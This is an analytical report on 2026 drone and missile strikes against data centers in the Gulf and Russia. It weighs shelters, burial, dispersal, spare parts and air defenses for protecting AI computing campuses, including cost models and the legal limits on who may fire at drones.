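Pure Data Centre Group, a London company, has more than a gigawatt of data center capacity in operation or development across Europe, the Middle East and Asia. By late April an Iranian missile or drone had damaged one of its sites, according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). AI Directory's *Pure Data Centre Group pauses Middle East investments after attack damage* identifies the site as a campus in Abu Dhabi and says shrapnel reportedly hit it, which suggests a near miss.

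The exact date, any local defenses, the length of any outage and any loss of data are not public. After the near miss, the company paused all its investments in the Middle East. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, told CNBC that "no one's going to run into a burning building".

### Yandex and the war in Ukraine

Kyiv described its attacks on Yandex as a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Public details are too scarce to establish the dates of those Russian strikes, the weapons used, the defenses nearby, the damage or any permanent losses, so the strikes can't be compared with the other cases.

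Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in four days.

- Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, caught fire in the early hours of 8 October and stopped operating. It housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026).
- Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, lost several modules on 9 October. Yandex had designed this site for more than 3,800 server racks and 63 megawatts of power.
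- Vladimir, east of Moscow, went completely offline on 11 October, according to Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*.

It is not publicly known how many drones attacked each site, how many Russia shot down, or what air defenses, if any, were nearby. Yandex had blurred the Sasovo and Kaluga sites on its online maps, but that would do little to hide them from a government with other satellite images.

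A few days later, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The extent of the damage is unclear. The main harm was probably delay, since the unfinished site had no customers to cut off.

#### Outages far from the sites

Yandex's email, payment, file storage and taxi services failed or worked poorly. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia had similar problems.

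The failures also spread to organizations that rent computing from Yandex or depend on others that do. The Insider reports that users had problems opening the websites of Russian Railways and several media outlets. Meduza lists an airport and a blood sugar monitoring service for people with diabetes among those affected. Some people with money in Yandex Pay said they couldn't buy food. Yandex said their funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again.

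#### What Yandex had restored by December

Yandex recovered access to most of its data within weeks. Its file storage service, Yandex Disk, had restored access to 96 percent of its data by 28 October, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). By 19 November the share was 99.55 percent and all main functions worked again, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). On 2 December Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) put the share at 99.99 percent.

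Business customers did worse, as Yandex Cloud, which rents out storage and computing, could not restore 2.84 percent of its customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex attributed it to critical equipment damage and to customers not having backups on its platform. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) also reports the company's statement that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has an interest in blaming missing backups, but AWS's customers had a similar experience.

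Replacing the machines will take longer. Experts told Kommersant in October that it would take about six months, or until around April 2027. Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* estimates up to six months for delivery of the equipment alone. It is unclear whether Sasovo or Vladimir was running again in early December. Yandex Disk has recovered, but the company could be serving its files from other sites.

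Yandex moved all three of its supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models, to a new location, so they were probably not destroyed, though they may not work. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations says Russia would struggle to replace. The Council expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia is already well behind. Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

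### Why national air defenses didn't save these sites

| Site | Date of strikes | Immediate effect | Latest known state | Permanent data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | 1 March | Two of three zones down | Two zones still under repair on 15 September | Everything held only in the third zone |
| AWS, Bahrain | 1 March, late March, 1 April; July claimed | One zone down, then the whole region | Region offline on 15 September | Everything held only in the region |
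| Pure Data Centre, Abu Dhabi | By late April | Reported shrapnel damage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yandex, Sasovo | 8 October | Site halted | Unclear; new equipment expected around April 2027 | 2.84% of cloud customers' data across the three Yandex sites |
| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | Several modules out | Same as Sasovo | Included above |
| Yandex, Vladimir | 11 October | Site offline | Same as Sasovo | Included above |
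| Sberbank, under construction | Mid-October | Unclear | Unknown | None likely |

By the UAE defense ministry's count, 21 drones struck civilian targets in the first two days of the war, just under 4 percent of the total. The drones that hit the two AWS sites were among those 21, unless they struck after the ministry finished its count on the afternoon of 1 March. Other buildings were hit too, so probably no more than a handful of drones stopped both data centers. An air force would consider a 4 percent leakage rate good, but the drones that got through were enough to disrupt service for AWS's customers.

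A few hits could do this much damage because most of a data center depends on shared power and cooling, and because a serious fire forces it to shut down. Kaluga is a partial exception. It lost several modules, but Yandex did not report that the whole site had stopped.

Air defenses can also be strong in one place and absent in another. The Gulf's Patriots, for example, mainly guarded bases and ports. Russia protects Moscow heavily, but Kaluga is about 150 km away. Low-flying drones there are far below the horizon of ground radars around Moscow, so the capital's batteries can do little to stop them.

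After the attack on Sasovo, Russia had one day to protect Kaluga and three to protect Vladimir. Truck-mounted guns could have reached each site in that time. Either Russia sent none, or those it sent were not enough.

Russia could have lost three sites even if its defenses stopped most drones overall. Suppose Ukraine had sent 10 drones at each of Yandex's six data centers and Russia had stopped 95 percent of them. Each site would still have had a 40 percent chance of at least one hit, so on average drones would have hit two or three of the six. But if Ukraine had sent 10 drones at each of only the three sites it hit, against the same defenses, the chance of hitting all three would have been about 6 percent. In that case, the three hits would suggest bigger raids or weaker defenses at those sites. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how many drones Ukraine sent and where.

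## Physical protection, dispersal and repair

Passive defense reduces the harm that drones and missiles do once they get past air defenses, using walls, nets, burial, spare parts and dispersal. Its value follows from a simple formula:

expected damage = expected leakers × damage per hit

In the power station example, an average of two weapons out of 50 get through. If each hit does $20 million of damage, the expected damage is $40 million. Halving the number of weapons that get through cuts this to $20 million, and so does halving the damage per hit. Doing both cuts it to $10 million.

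The costs can be very different, though. To cut the expected number of leakers from two to one, the crew would have to fire a third interceptor at 32 of the 50 weapons, which would cost $128 million in Patriots in every raid. The station pays for a wall once, and the wall works without warning or permission to fire.

The formula assumes that every hit does about the same damage. In practice, a site should first protect whatever it can't run without, even if other buildings cost more.

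### Ukraine's three levels of protection

Ukraine began protecting its substations after Russia's mass attacks of autumn 2022 caused a nationwide blackout. A substation can cover several dozen hectares, which is too much to enclose. The heavier protection therefore goes mainly around autotransformers, the large transformers that link lines of different voltages, because they are expensive and hard to replace.

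The grid operator, Ukrenergo, shared the work with a government body, the Restoration Agency. Most of the costs and results in the table come from Business Censor's *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), with costs converted at 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The count of sandbagged sites comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025). In Rubryka's *Ukraine introduces three-tier protection against Russian attacks at energy facilities* (2023), Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, explained which weapons each level of protection should stop.

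| Level | Meant to stop | Cost | Built by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with rock or sand) | Blast and fragments from near misses | Lowest of the three | 90 facilities |
| II: concrete shelter around a transformer | Direct drone hits, missile fragments | About $3 million each (Ukrenergo); $5–12 million (Restoration Agency) | 69 transformers sheltered and connected, about 50 more under way |
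| III: large permanent structure | Direct hits by single missiles | About $106 million per contract | None finished |

Sandbags help because near misses are common. Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of Ukraine's Energy Research Center, says in Tkachenko's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* that fragments from an explosion 20 m away can disable equipment. A circle with a 20 m radius covers over 1,200 square meters, while a 10 m square transformer at its center covers only 100. If weapons landed at random inside that circle, near misses would outnumber direct hits by more than ten to one.

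The concrete shelters have done well against drones. Kharchenko visited a substation that kept working after six Shaheds attacked it overnight. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that some shelters had taken up to 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Shmyhal has an interest in praising the program, but a parliamentary commission that sharply criticized its costs also judged the shelters effective. By October 2025 the commission knew of only one missile that had broken through a finished shelter and destroyed the transformer inside. Russia destroyed several other transformers whose shelters were unfinished.

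Shmyhal also argued that concrete shelters are a better investment than Patriot interceptors because a shelter costs less than one interceptor. A shelter is cheaper at Ukrenergo's prices, but not at the Restoration Agency's. The two also protect against different weapons, since Ukraine needs its Patriots for ballistic missiles and engineers designed the shelters to withstand drones.

The attempt to build missile-proof structures failed. Work began at 22 substations but stopped with the structures 10 to 56 percent complete. Shmyhal called them an experiment, according to UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun*, and foreign donors declined to pay for them before anyone had tested the design. Kharchenko says that protecting a substation this way costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside it, so the same money would buy several complete sets of spares.

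Power plants are even harder to protect. Serhii Sukhomlyn, the head of the Restoration Agency, said that enclosing one large thermal plant would take about five years and cost tens of billions of hryvnias, and called the idea unrealistic. Plant owners shelter a few vital parts and otherwise rely on air defense and repairs.

### Audits and unfinished shelters

Most critics object to how officials carried out the program, not to the idea. Ukraine's state auditors found that at the end of 2024 the drone shelters were less than 75 percent ready and the missile shelters less than 25 percent, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025). The Restoration Agency had spent 18.7 billion of the 30 billion hryvnias it received. It awarded contracts without open bidding, often to companies with no experience in such work. The parliamentary commission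 found that it paid three to four times market prices.

The agency also misallocated its money. By its own figures, at least 16 billion of the 27.8 billion hryvnias it spent from 2023 to 2025 went to the missile structures. At Ukrenergo's average price, that 16 billion would have paid for about 130 drone shelters, more than enough for every transformer still without one.

Corruption may also have slowed the work. In November 2025, Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau released recordings in which officials appear to discuss kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent on shelters for nuclear plants.

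A newer program around Kyiv has gone no better. Focus' *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) reports that contractors had finished none of the 26 planned structures by November 2026, after a third deadline had passed. They had received 750 million hryvnias in advance, from a budget of 1.8 billion (about $40 million). The military's General Staff found that some designs didn't account for drones. According to Ukrinform, the regional administration replied that the structures had been 40 percent ready in July and that it was handing them to the Restoration Agency to finish.

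### Nets and cages

A net or steel cage is meant to stop a drone, or set off its warhead, a few meters before it reaches the equipment. Blast weakens quickly with distance, so even a short gap helps, though fragments can still pierce a thin-walled fuel tank. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists anti-drone netting among the lighter measures Ukraine uses on its energy sites.

Russian oil companies have put up frames with nets or cables around storage tanks and refinery units. It is hard to judge how well these barriers work, because the companies rarely disclose which drones the barriers stopped. Much less is publicly known about the use of such barriers at Gulf refineries and depots.

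Faster drones are likely to make nets less useful. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a jet drone at 400 km/h hits a net with about five times the energy of a propeller drone of the same weight at 180 km/h. Nets do nothing against ballistic missiles. They suit a row of tanks better than a whole refinery, which has tall columns and long runs of pipe that are difficult to cover.

### Plans to bury, hide or spread out data centers

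The UAE is redesigning its largest AI project because of Iran's attacks, according to an 11 September Reuters report that cites six people familiar with the plans (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original design put 5 gigawatts of computing on one 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of the sources said the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

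Officials are considering putting some of the buildings underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. Other likely changes include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors and jammers. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead on its original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters couldn't determine how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost.

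If the UAE built ten 500-megawatt sites instead of one 5-gigawatt campus, an attack that disabled one site would take out a tenth of the capacity. But each site would need its own close defenses, and eight interceptor drone crews per site would require about 1,600 people in total. Their pay would be $80 million a year, which is small next to the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE alone, so finding and training the crews would probably be harder than paying them.

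Russia began discussing similar measures after Ukraine hit Yandex. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev urged operators to consider underground sites and said they were better than moving abroad, according to Life.ru's *Минцифры предложило переносить российские дата-центры под землю* (2026). Vedomosti reported that Rostelecom, a large telecoms company, may build underground data centers with the mining company Nornickel. BFM.ru's *«Ростелеком» планирует строить подземные ЦОДы с повышенной защитой от внешних угроз* (2026) mentions disused coal pits as possible sites.

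In late November President Vladimir Putin ordered a program to build data centers in coal-mining regions, starting with Kuzbass and Yakutia, according to CNews' *Путин поручил строить «дата-центры судного дня» в угледобывающих регионах России* (2026). Kuzbass is more than 3,000 km from Ukraine, so a propeller drone would need about 17 hours to get there, giving Russian defenders many chances to intercept it. These are all plans, and none of them protects the data centers Russia uses now.

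Another Russian idea is to camouflage data centers (Cawley, 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). Camouflage could confuse a drone that steers by camera in its last seconds, or make it harder to tell which buildings hold the power equipment. But it wouldn't stop weapons guided to the site's coordinates, and thermal cameras can detect the large amount of heat a big data center gives off.

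### What makes building underground difficult

Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports an estimate by Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, that a new underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. At that price, an average data center of 100,000 square feet would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and computers. It would take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Existing bunkers can be cheaper. Hall's company priced one of 54,000 square feet at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

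Burying an AI data center may add only modestly to its total cost, because most of the money goes on chips and other equipment. If Stargate UAE had 4 million square feet of buildings, burying them at an extra $1,000 per square foot would add $4 billion, or 13 percent of the project's $30 billion. A delay of a year or more could matter more to the owner, because newer chips would outperform the ones it had ordered.

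Heat is a bigger obstacle. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a 1-gigawatt site has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. If water carried it away and warmed by 10°C, pumps would have to move about 24 cubic meters of water every second. The surrounding rock can't absorb that much heat for long, so it has to go into the air or a body of water outside.

The cooling towers or fans therefore stay on the surface, along with the power lines, the main transformers and the air intakes and exhausts of the backup generators. An attacker could shut down the site by hitting this equipment, without damaging the computers. In a hall with 10 megawatts of computers and 10,000 cubic meters of air, the air would warm by 20°C in about 25 seconds if cooling stopped and nothing else absorbed the heat. Metal and water in the equipment would slow the warming, but the computers would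 still have to shut down within minutes.

Burial is therefore better at saving the chips than at keeping them running. To keep working, a site also needs many small cooling and power units, including spares, with walls between them. If it has 20 cooling units and needs 16, it can lose four before it has to switch off any computers. Firefighters cut the power at Amazon's site in the UAE. Separate power supplies and fire barriers for each hall would help firefighters deal with one hall without cutting power to the rest.

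### Copies in other regions

Murat Kantarcioglu, a data security specialist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to store copies in different regions. Customers pay more to send data farther away, so many keep their copies nearby, but one war can endanger every site in a country. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers recovered by moving to other regions.

Many online services can move in the same way, if the other region has enough free computers. Training a large AI model is harder to move, because thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results.

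Splitting a training run between sites takes expensive connections or changes to the training method. Suppose two sites each run half of the training for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After each step, they exchange two bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries 1 terabit per second. If the computing takes 10 seconds per step, the chips spend over 60 percent of their time waiting. A link ten times as fast cuts the wait to 1.6 seconds. Companies have trained models across linked data centers, and some methods let the sites exchange results less often.

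Spreading a training run across several sites can also add points of failure. If five sites each have an independent 10 percent chance of being knocked out and the run needs all of them, its chance of stopping is 41 percent, compared with 10 percent at a single site. Dispersal helps only if the run can continue on the other four sites when one is lost.

The training already done is much easier to protect. A saved copy of that model, with everything needed to resume training, might take up about 14 terabytes. An ordinary long-distance link of 100 gigabits per second could send it to another region in about 20 minutes. If the company sent a copy every hour, losing the site would set training back by an hour or two. The company would still have to find thousands of other chips to continue, and few companies can afford to leave that many idle.

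### Spare parts and repair times

A site that attackers hit repeatedly works for this share of the time:

time between disabling hits ÷ (time between disabling hits + repair time)

If a site runs for six months after each repair before it is hit again, and each repair takes six months, it works half the time. Experts expected Yandex to need about that long for repairs. If spare parts cut each repair to two weeks, the site works 93 percent of the time. Halving the repair time increases the share of time a site works by as much as doubling the time it runs before the next hit.

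Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's board, says in DSnews' *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (2026) that Ukrainian crews can fix much of the damage to a substation within two or three hours if no second strike follows. Russia has therefore begun trying to prolong repairs. Because the main transformers are fairly well protected, it now often uses missiles with cluster warheads that burst over a substation and damage switches, relays and measuring equipment across a wide area. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repeat strikes damage equipment before crews finish repairing it. Ukrenergo had already started building shelters for the main control points of its substations.

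Repair also depends on having spare equipment. Yuryk says that Ukrenergo has received more than €1 billion in donations since 2022 and puts aid money mainly into its emergency stock of equipment. Few factories make high-voltage equipment, so a large transformer often takes two years or more to arrive. A stockpile helps only if the owner buys it before an attack and stores it away from the site. RUSI's *Fighting for the Light* recommends stockpiling transformers and giving towns small gas-fired generators, which could run essential services while crews repair the grid.

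A data center can also keep spare transformers, pumps and cooling units, which cost little compared with its computers. Spare chips for the whole site would cost nearly as much as the site itself, so it makes sense to put the chips behind the strongest walls and keep spares for everything else.

### Interceptors or walls for the same money

Consider an invented data center that depends on 20 outdoor units, each a transformer or a cooling plant. Its owner has $60 million to spend and three options:

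- 20 concrete shelters at $3 million each
- 15 Patriot interceptors at $4 million each, for a battery that already covers the site
- eight interceptor drone crews for about six years, at $8 million a year, with the rest spent on drones and radar

One raid has 20 propeller drones, each of which destroys a $10 million unit if it gets through. The other has 10 ballistic missiles, each of which does $20 million of damage. Suppose a shelter cuts the damage from a drone by 90 percent but the damage from a missile by only 25 percent, mostly by stopping fragments from near misses. A Patriot has a kill probability of 0.8. The crews defending against the drones can launch 16 interceptors during the raid, and 60 percent of them succeed.

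| Spending | Damage from 20 drones | Damage from 10 ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | $200 million |
| Shelters | $20 million | $150 million |
| Patriot interceptors | $80 million | $24 million |
| Interceptor drone crews | $104 million | $200 million |

The shelters are clearly best against drones, and the Patriots against missiles. The shelters compare better in a longer war, because the Patriots are gone after one raid. A second drone raid would bring total damage to $280 million with the Patriots, compared with $40 million with the shelters. Against missiles, the Patriots stay ahead for three raids and the shelters overtake them in the fourth, if the owner repairs everything between raids.

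The result also depends on the price of concrete shelters. If each cost the $5–12 million that Ukraine's Restoration Agency paid, the owner could afford only 5 to 12 of them, and the drone raid would do $92–155 million of damage. The Patriots would then be the better choice against drones too, at least for the first raid.

If the site faced one raid of each kind, the shelters alone would leave it with $170 million of damage, and the Patriots alone, all saved for the missiles, would leave it with $224 million. An owner who could spend $120 million on both would suffer $38 million of damage, because the shelters would protect against the drones while the crew kept every Patriot for the missiles.

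## Whether AI data centers could be defended as priority assets

Murphy of Georgia Tech writes that commercial data centers "lack dedicated air defenses". Whether they get any in a war depends on what else commanders want to protect, who pays for the weapons, and who is allowed to fire them.

### How commanders rank what to defend

American doctrine, set out in the military's Joint Publication 3-01, uses two lists. Planners first draw up a critical asset list, which ranks everything worth defending in each phase of a campaign. They judge each asset by three things:

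- criticality, or how much its loss would hurt
- vulnerability, or how easily an attack could damage it (some Army manuals add how quickly it could recover)
- threat, or how likely the enemy is to attack it, and with what

The commander then assigns the available defenses by priority. The assets that receive defenses make up the defended asset list, and the remaining critical assets are left undefended.

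There is a good case for treating some data centers as critical. Abu Dhabi runs 950 government services for 2.5 million residents on a platform that depends on Microsoft's cloud and the Emirati company G42, according to Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. The US military's $9 billion cloud contract includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to RUSI. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general quoted by Fortune (2026), says that nearly every military function depends on handling large amounts of data quickly. Experts told Axios in *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that the Pentagon has little spare computing to replace what it might lose in a war. A strike on 11 March hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted pay for parts of the Iranian military, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*.

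But a data center competes for air defenses with cities, air bases, ports and power stations, and in the Gulf with desalination plants that supply drinking water. Online services can often move to another region, but a city needs a water supply nearby. Losing a cluster of chips used to train AI models may not kill anyone. In the first days of a war, a commander also needs air bases and ports to keep fighting and bring in reinforcements.

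Data centers rank much higher if sites are ranked by the money that defending them would save. Suppose a campus costs $40 billion and its equipment is useful for five years. Each month offline then wastes about $670 million. If a missile had an 80 percent chance of hitting and would stop the campus for a month, one interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8 would prevent about $430 million of losses on average. That is more than twice the damage from the strike on the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters. A commander might still defend the headquarters first, because money doesn't measure its value in a war.

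The case for defending a data center also depends on its size and function. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026), a researcher at the Middle East Institute in Washington, asks whether states should defend a data center like a hospital or like a military base. Soliman suggests that a 50-megawatt site may serve only local businesses, while a 5-gigawatt cluster starts to resemble strategic infrastructure.

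An American-owned data center abroad may not have an obvious place on anyone's list of assets to defend. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that no legal framework defines Washington's obligations to privately owned, US-linked AI sites in other countries. Even within the United States, no single agency is responsible for data centers, because they are not one of the 16 sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Emily Harding of CSIS wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without naming the companies. That might deter some attacks, but a battery commander in Abu Dhabi could not use it to decide which missile to shoot at.

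### A defense for one campus

Consider an invented one-gigawatt AI campus. Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $30–50 billion, so we can use $40 billion.

In a Modern War Institute article, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana that covers 13,000 acres, or about 7 square kilometers per gigawatt. The original Stargate UAE plan would cover about 5 square kilometers per gigawatt. A proposed campus in Utah would cover about 18, although much of that land could be empty. Our campus measures 2 km by 3 km, or 6 square kilometers.

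The table lists one possible defense. The prices for the battery, guns and sensors are assumptions, and the others come from figures used earlier.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One medium-range battery of the Patriot type, with an all-round radar | $400 million |
| 96 interceptors, one full load, at $4 million each | $384 million |
| Eight radar-directed guns at $20 million each | $160 million |
| Local radars, cameras and microphones | $40 million |
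| 2,000 interceptor drones at $2,500 each | $5 million |
| Total | about $1 billion |

That is 2.5 percent of the campus's cost. If the battery, guns and sensors cost twice as much, the share would be 4 percent.

The defense needs about 330 people: 90 for the battery, 160 to keep eight interceptor drone crews on duty around the clock, and 80 for the guns. Their pay would come to roughly $24 million a year.

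The owner of a campus in the Gulf already faces costs larger than that of the defense. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* reports that the capital cost of new data centers there is expected to rise by 15 to 20 percent, which would be $6–8 billion for this campus. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) assumes that war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the capital cost a year. That would be $200 million a year for this campus, so five years of premiums would equal the cost of the whole defense.

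### Testing it against three kinds of raid

The test keeps the earlier assumptions. Each crew can launch two interceptor drones at propeller drones that arrive together, or one at jet drones, and 60 percent of the interceptors succeed, which is generous against jets. The four guns nearest the raid can each fire eight bursts at propeller drones or three at jets, and half the bursts hit. The guns fire no more than three bursts at any one drone. The battery has ten guidance channels, enough to engage 40 drones in two minutes. Ballistic missiles that arrive together come down too fast for the battery to reuse a channel, so it can engage only ten of them.

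Against 20 propeller drones, the crews' 16 interceptors destroy 9.6 on average. The guns fire three bursts at each of the remaining 10.4 drones, and an eighth of them, or 1.3, get through. The other rows use the same calculation. The last column shows how many of the battery's expensive interceptors the crew uses.

| Raid on the campus | Expected leakers | Battery interceptors used |
|---|---|---|
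| 20 propeller drones | 1.3 | 0 |
| 20 jet drones, battery holds its fire | 9 | 0 |
| 20 jet drones, battery fires one at each | 0.1 | 20 |
| 200 propeller drones at once | 136 | 80 |
| 200 propeller drones in ten separate waves | 13 | 0 |
| 20 propeller drones and 10 ballistic missiles | 1.3 drones, 0.4 missiles | 20 |
| 20 propeller drones and 20 ballistic missiles | 1.3 drones, 10.4 missiles | 20 |

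The cheap weapons work well against a small raid of slow drones. Against jets, the crew must either take nine hits or fire $80 million worth of interceptors. The battery can fire that many four times before it has to reload.

If 200 drones arrived at once, they would overwhelm the campus's point defense, and 136 would get through. If a national network shot down 90 percent of them along the way, only 20 would reach the campus, and on average 1.3 would get through. How well the same weapons protect the campus therefore depends mostly on what happens before the drones come within reach. A $1 billion point defense makes sense as the last layer of a national defense but very little sense as a replacement for one.

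Twenty ballistic missiles arriving together are also too many, because one battery can engage only ten of them at once. A second battery would let the defenders engage all 20 and reduce the expected number getting through to 0.8. It would add about $800 million, bringing the defense to 4.5 percent of the campus's cost.

Whether 1.3 drones would shut down one hall or the whole campus depends on how well the owner has separated and sheltered the power and cooling systems.

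### Which limit comes first

An owner who can raise $40 billion for one campus can probably raise another $1 billion to defend it. Hiring 330 people to run the defenses is harder, especially drone pilots, but a rich company or state could do it in a year or two.

The first limit on defending a campus is probably the power supply outside its fence. The guns reach 4 km, but the lines that bring in a gigawatt may run for 100 km or more, through substations that also serve other customers. If the grid failed, diesel generators could run the campus for a while, but at a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour they would burn 6 million liters a day, or about 200 truckloads. A power station on the campus would avoid the long power lines, but most such stations would still depend on a gas pipeline.

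The owner can reduce this risk with two connections on separate routes, sheltered transformers and spares. Beyond that, the campus depends on how well the country defends and repairs its grid. Ukraine's experience suggests that a site won't run normally if the grid supplying it is failing, however well its own guns perform.

Against an enemy with ballistic missiles, the next constraint is the supply of interceptors. The 96 in the table equal about 12 percent of the Patriot interceptors that the United States had left in July 2026, and a new buyer would have to wait behind existing customers.

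### Fifty campuses

Vogt and Kollars imagine an economy that depends on a few dozen huge campuses. Fifty campuses like our example would cost $2 trillion, and defending them all the same way would cost about $50 billion. Money still doesn't look like the obstacle. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment say America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, so $50 billion is about four weeks of that spending.

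The supply of interceptors is now by far the tightest limit. Filling the launchers once would take 4,800 PAC-3s, about six times what the United States had in July and more than seven years of Lockheed's current output. Even at the planned 2,000 a year, these campuses would use all production for almost two and a half years, leaving none for Ukraine, the Gulf states or the US Army. Fifty batteries would also be most of the Army's total, assuming each of its 16 battalions has four.

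Sharing batteries would reduce the number needed where campuses are close together. If each battery could cover five campuses, ten batteries could cover fifty, and filling their launchers once would take 960 interceptors. That is still more than the whole American stock in July, and if the enemy attacked all the campuses, each would have a fifth as many interceptors as it would with its own battery.

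A better plan would leave out Patriot batteries wherever short- and medium-range missiles are not a serious threat, as in most of the United States. Vogt and Kollars think that being inside American or Chinese borders protects data centers from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Guns, sensors and interceptor drones for 50 campuses would cost about $10 billion. The limit would then be crews, because the 50 sites would need 12,000 people, including 8,000 for the interceptor drones, whose pilots are hard to train.

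Even the cheaper plan goes far beyond what Washington is discussing. American Security Project calls for at least $2 billion of extra spending by 2030 on cyber and physical defenses for the country's AI infrastructure. That money would buy more protection against the domestic threats the group describes, such as insiders and people throwing homemade explosives at generators, than against air or missile attack. Those domestic threats are also more likely for a campus in a peaceful country.

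### Who may shoot

In the United States, the owner of our campus could buy most of the sensors but could not legally use the weapons. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime, and communications law forbids private jamming. Congress has given the military, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security limited powers to stop drones that threaten certain sites. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense act, extended such powers to trained state and local police but not to companies.

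These rules mostly concern small drones in peacetime, and they would not stop the armed forces from defending a campus in a war. But crews need to be in place and trained before the first raid. Under these laws, they would have to be soldiers or police, and a company could not put them there just by paying. Axios reports that earlier drone scares in the United States had already shown that plans and equipment for dealing with drones over the suburbs were poor.

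Ukraine has gone further than any other country in letting private companies fire air defense weapons. The air force commands the companies' crews, so the program is a better model for our campus than an independent private force would be.

Russia is moving in the same direction but has made less progress. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the Russian state news site Vesti in October that the state had recently relaxed its ban on selling such weapons to private owners. But he said companies have no specialists who know how to run air defenses. Russian data centers mostly rely on metal screens for now. Lukatsky expects jammers and other anti-drone equipment to follow, but thinks stopping missiles will remain the state's job.

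In August, ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reported that Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup, was offering to protect data centers, airports and power grids with autonomous interceptor drones. The company would place the interceptors in sealed containers on the customer's site. When sensors identified a threat, an interceptor would break through the lid and steer by camera, so jamming satellite signals would not stop it. The Hunter model is a quadcopter for slow, low-flying drones, and the Sable model has a jet engine for faster targets.

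If it worked, this design would need far fewer people than our 160-person drone force. The company planned trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026, and the report includes no combat results or prices. Automatic launch makes the legal problem harder, because software at a data center would have to classify an approaching aircraft as hostile or not. An American customer would still need someone with legal authority to approve the shot.

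Armed defenses can also change a site's legal position. A gun battery is a lawful military target, so placing one beside a civilian building puts the people inside at some risk. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once fighting starts. An isolated campus is therefore easier to arm than a data center in a city center.

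### Whether Golden Dome would cover them

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States. In the January 2025 executive order that started it, the administration promised to defend critical infrastructure as well as citizens against attack from the air. It also ordered two military commands to propose a ranked list of locations to defend against attacks on cities and industry by nuclear-armed enemies. This amounts to a national defended asset list, and it is not public. Defense.info wrote in August that the Pentagon had not yet fully applied Golden Dome's approach to AI data centers.

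The best-known part of the plan would put interceptors in orbit to hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning. These interceptors would attack a missile before anyone knew where it was going, so a data center in Montana would get the same protection as Washington, and planners would not have to rank sites for this layer.

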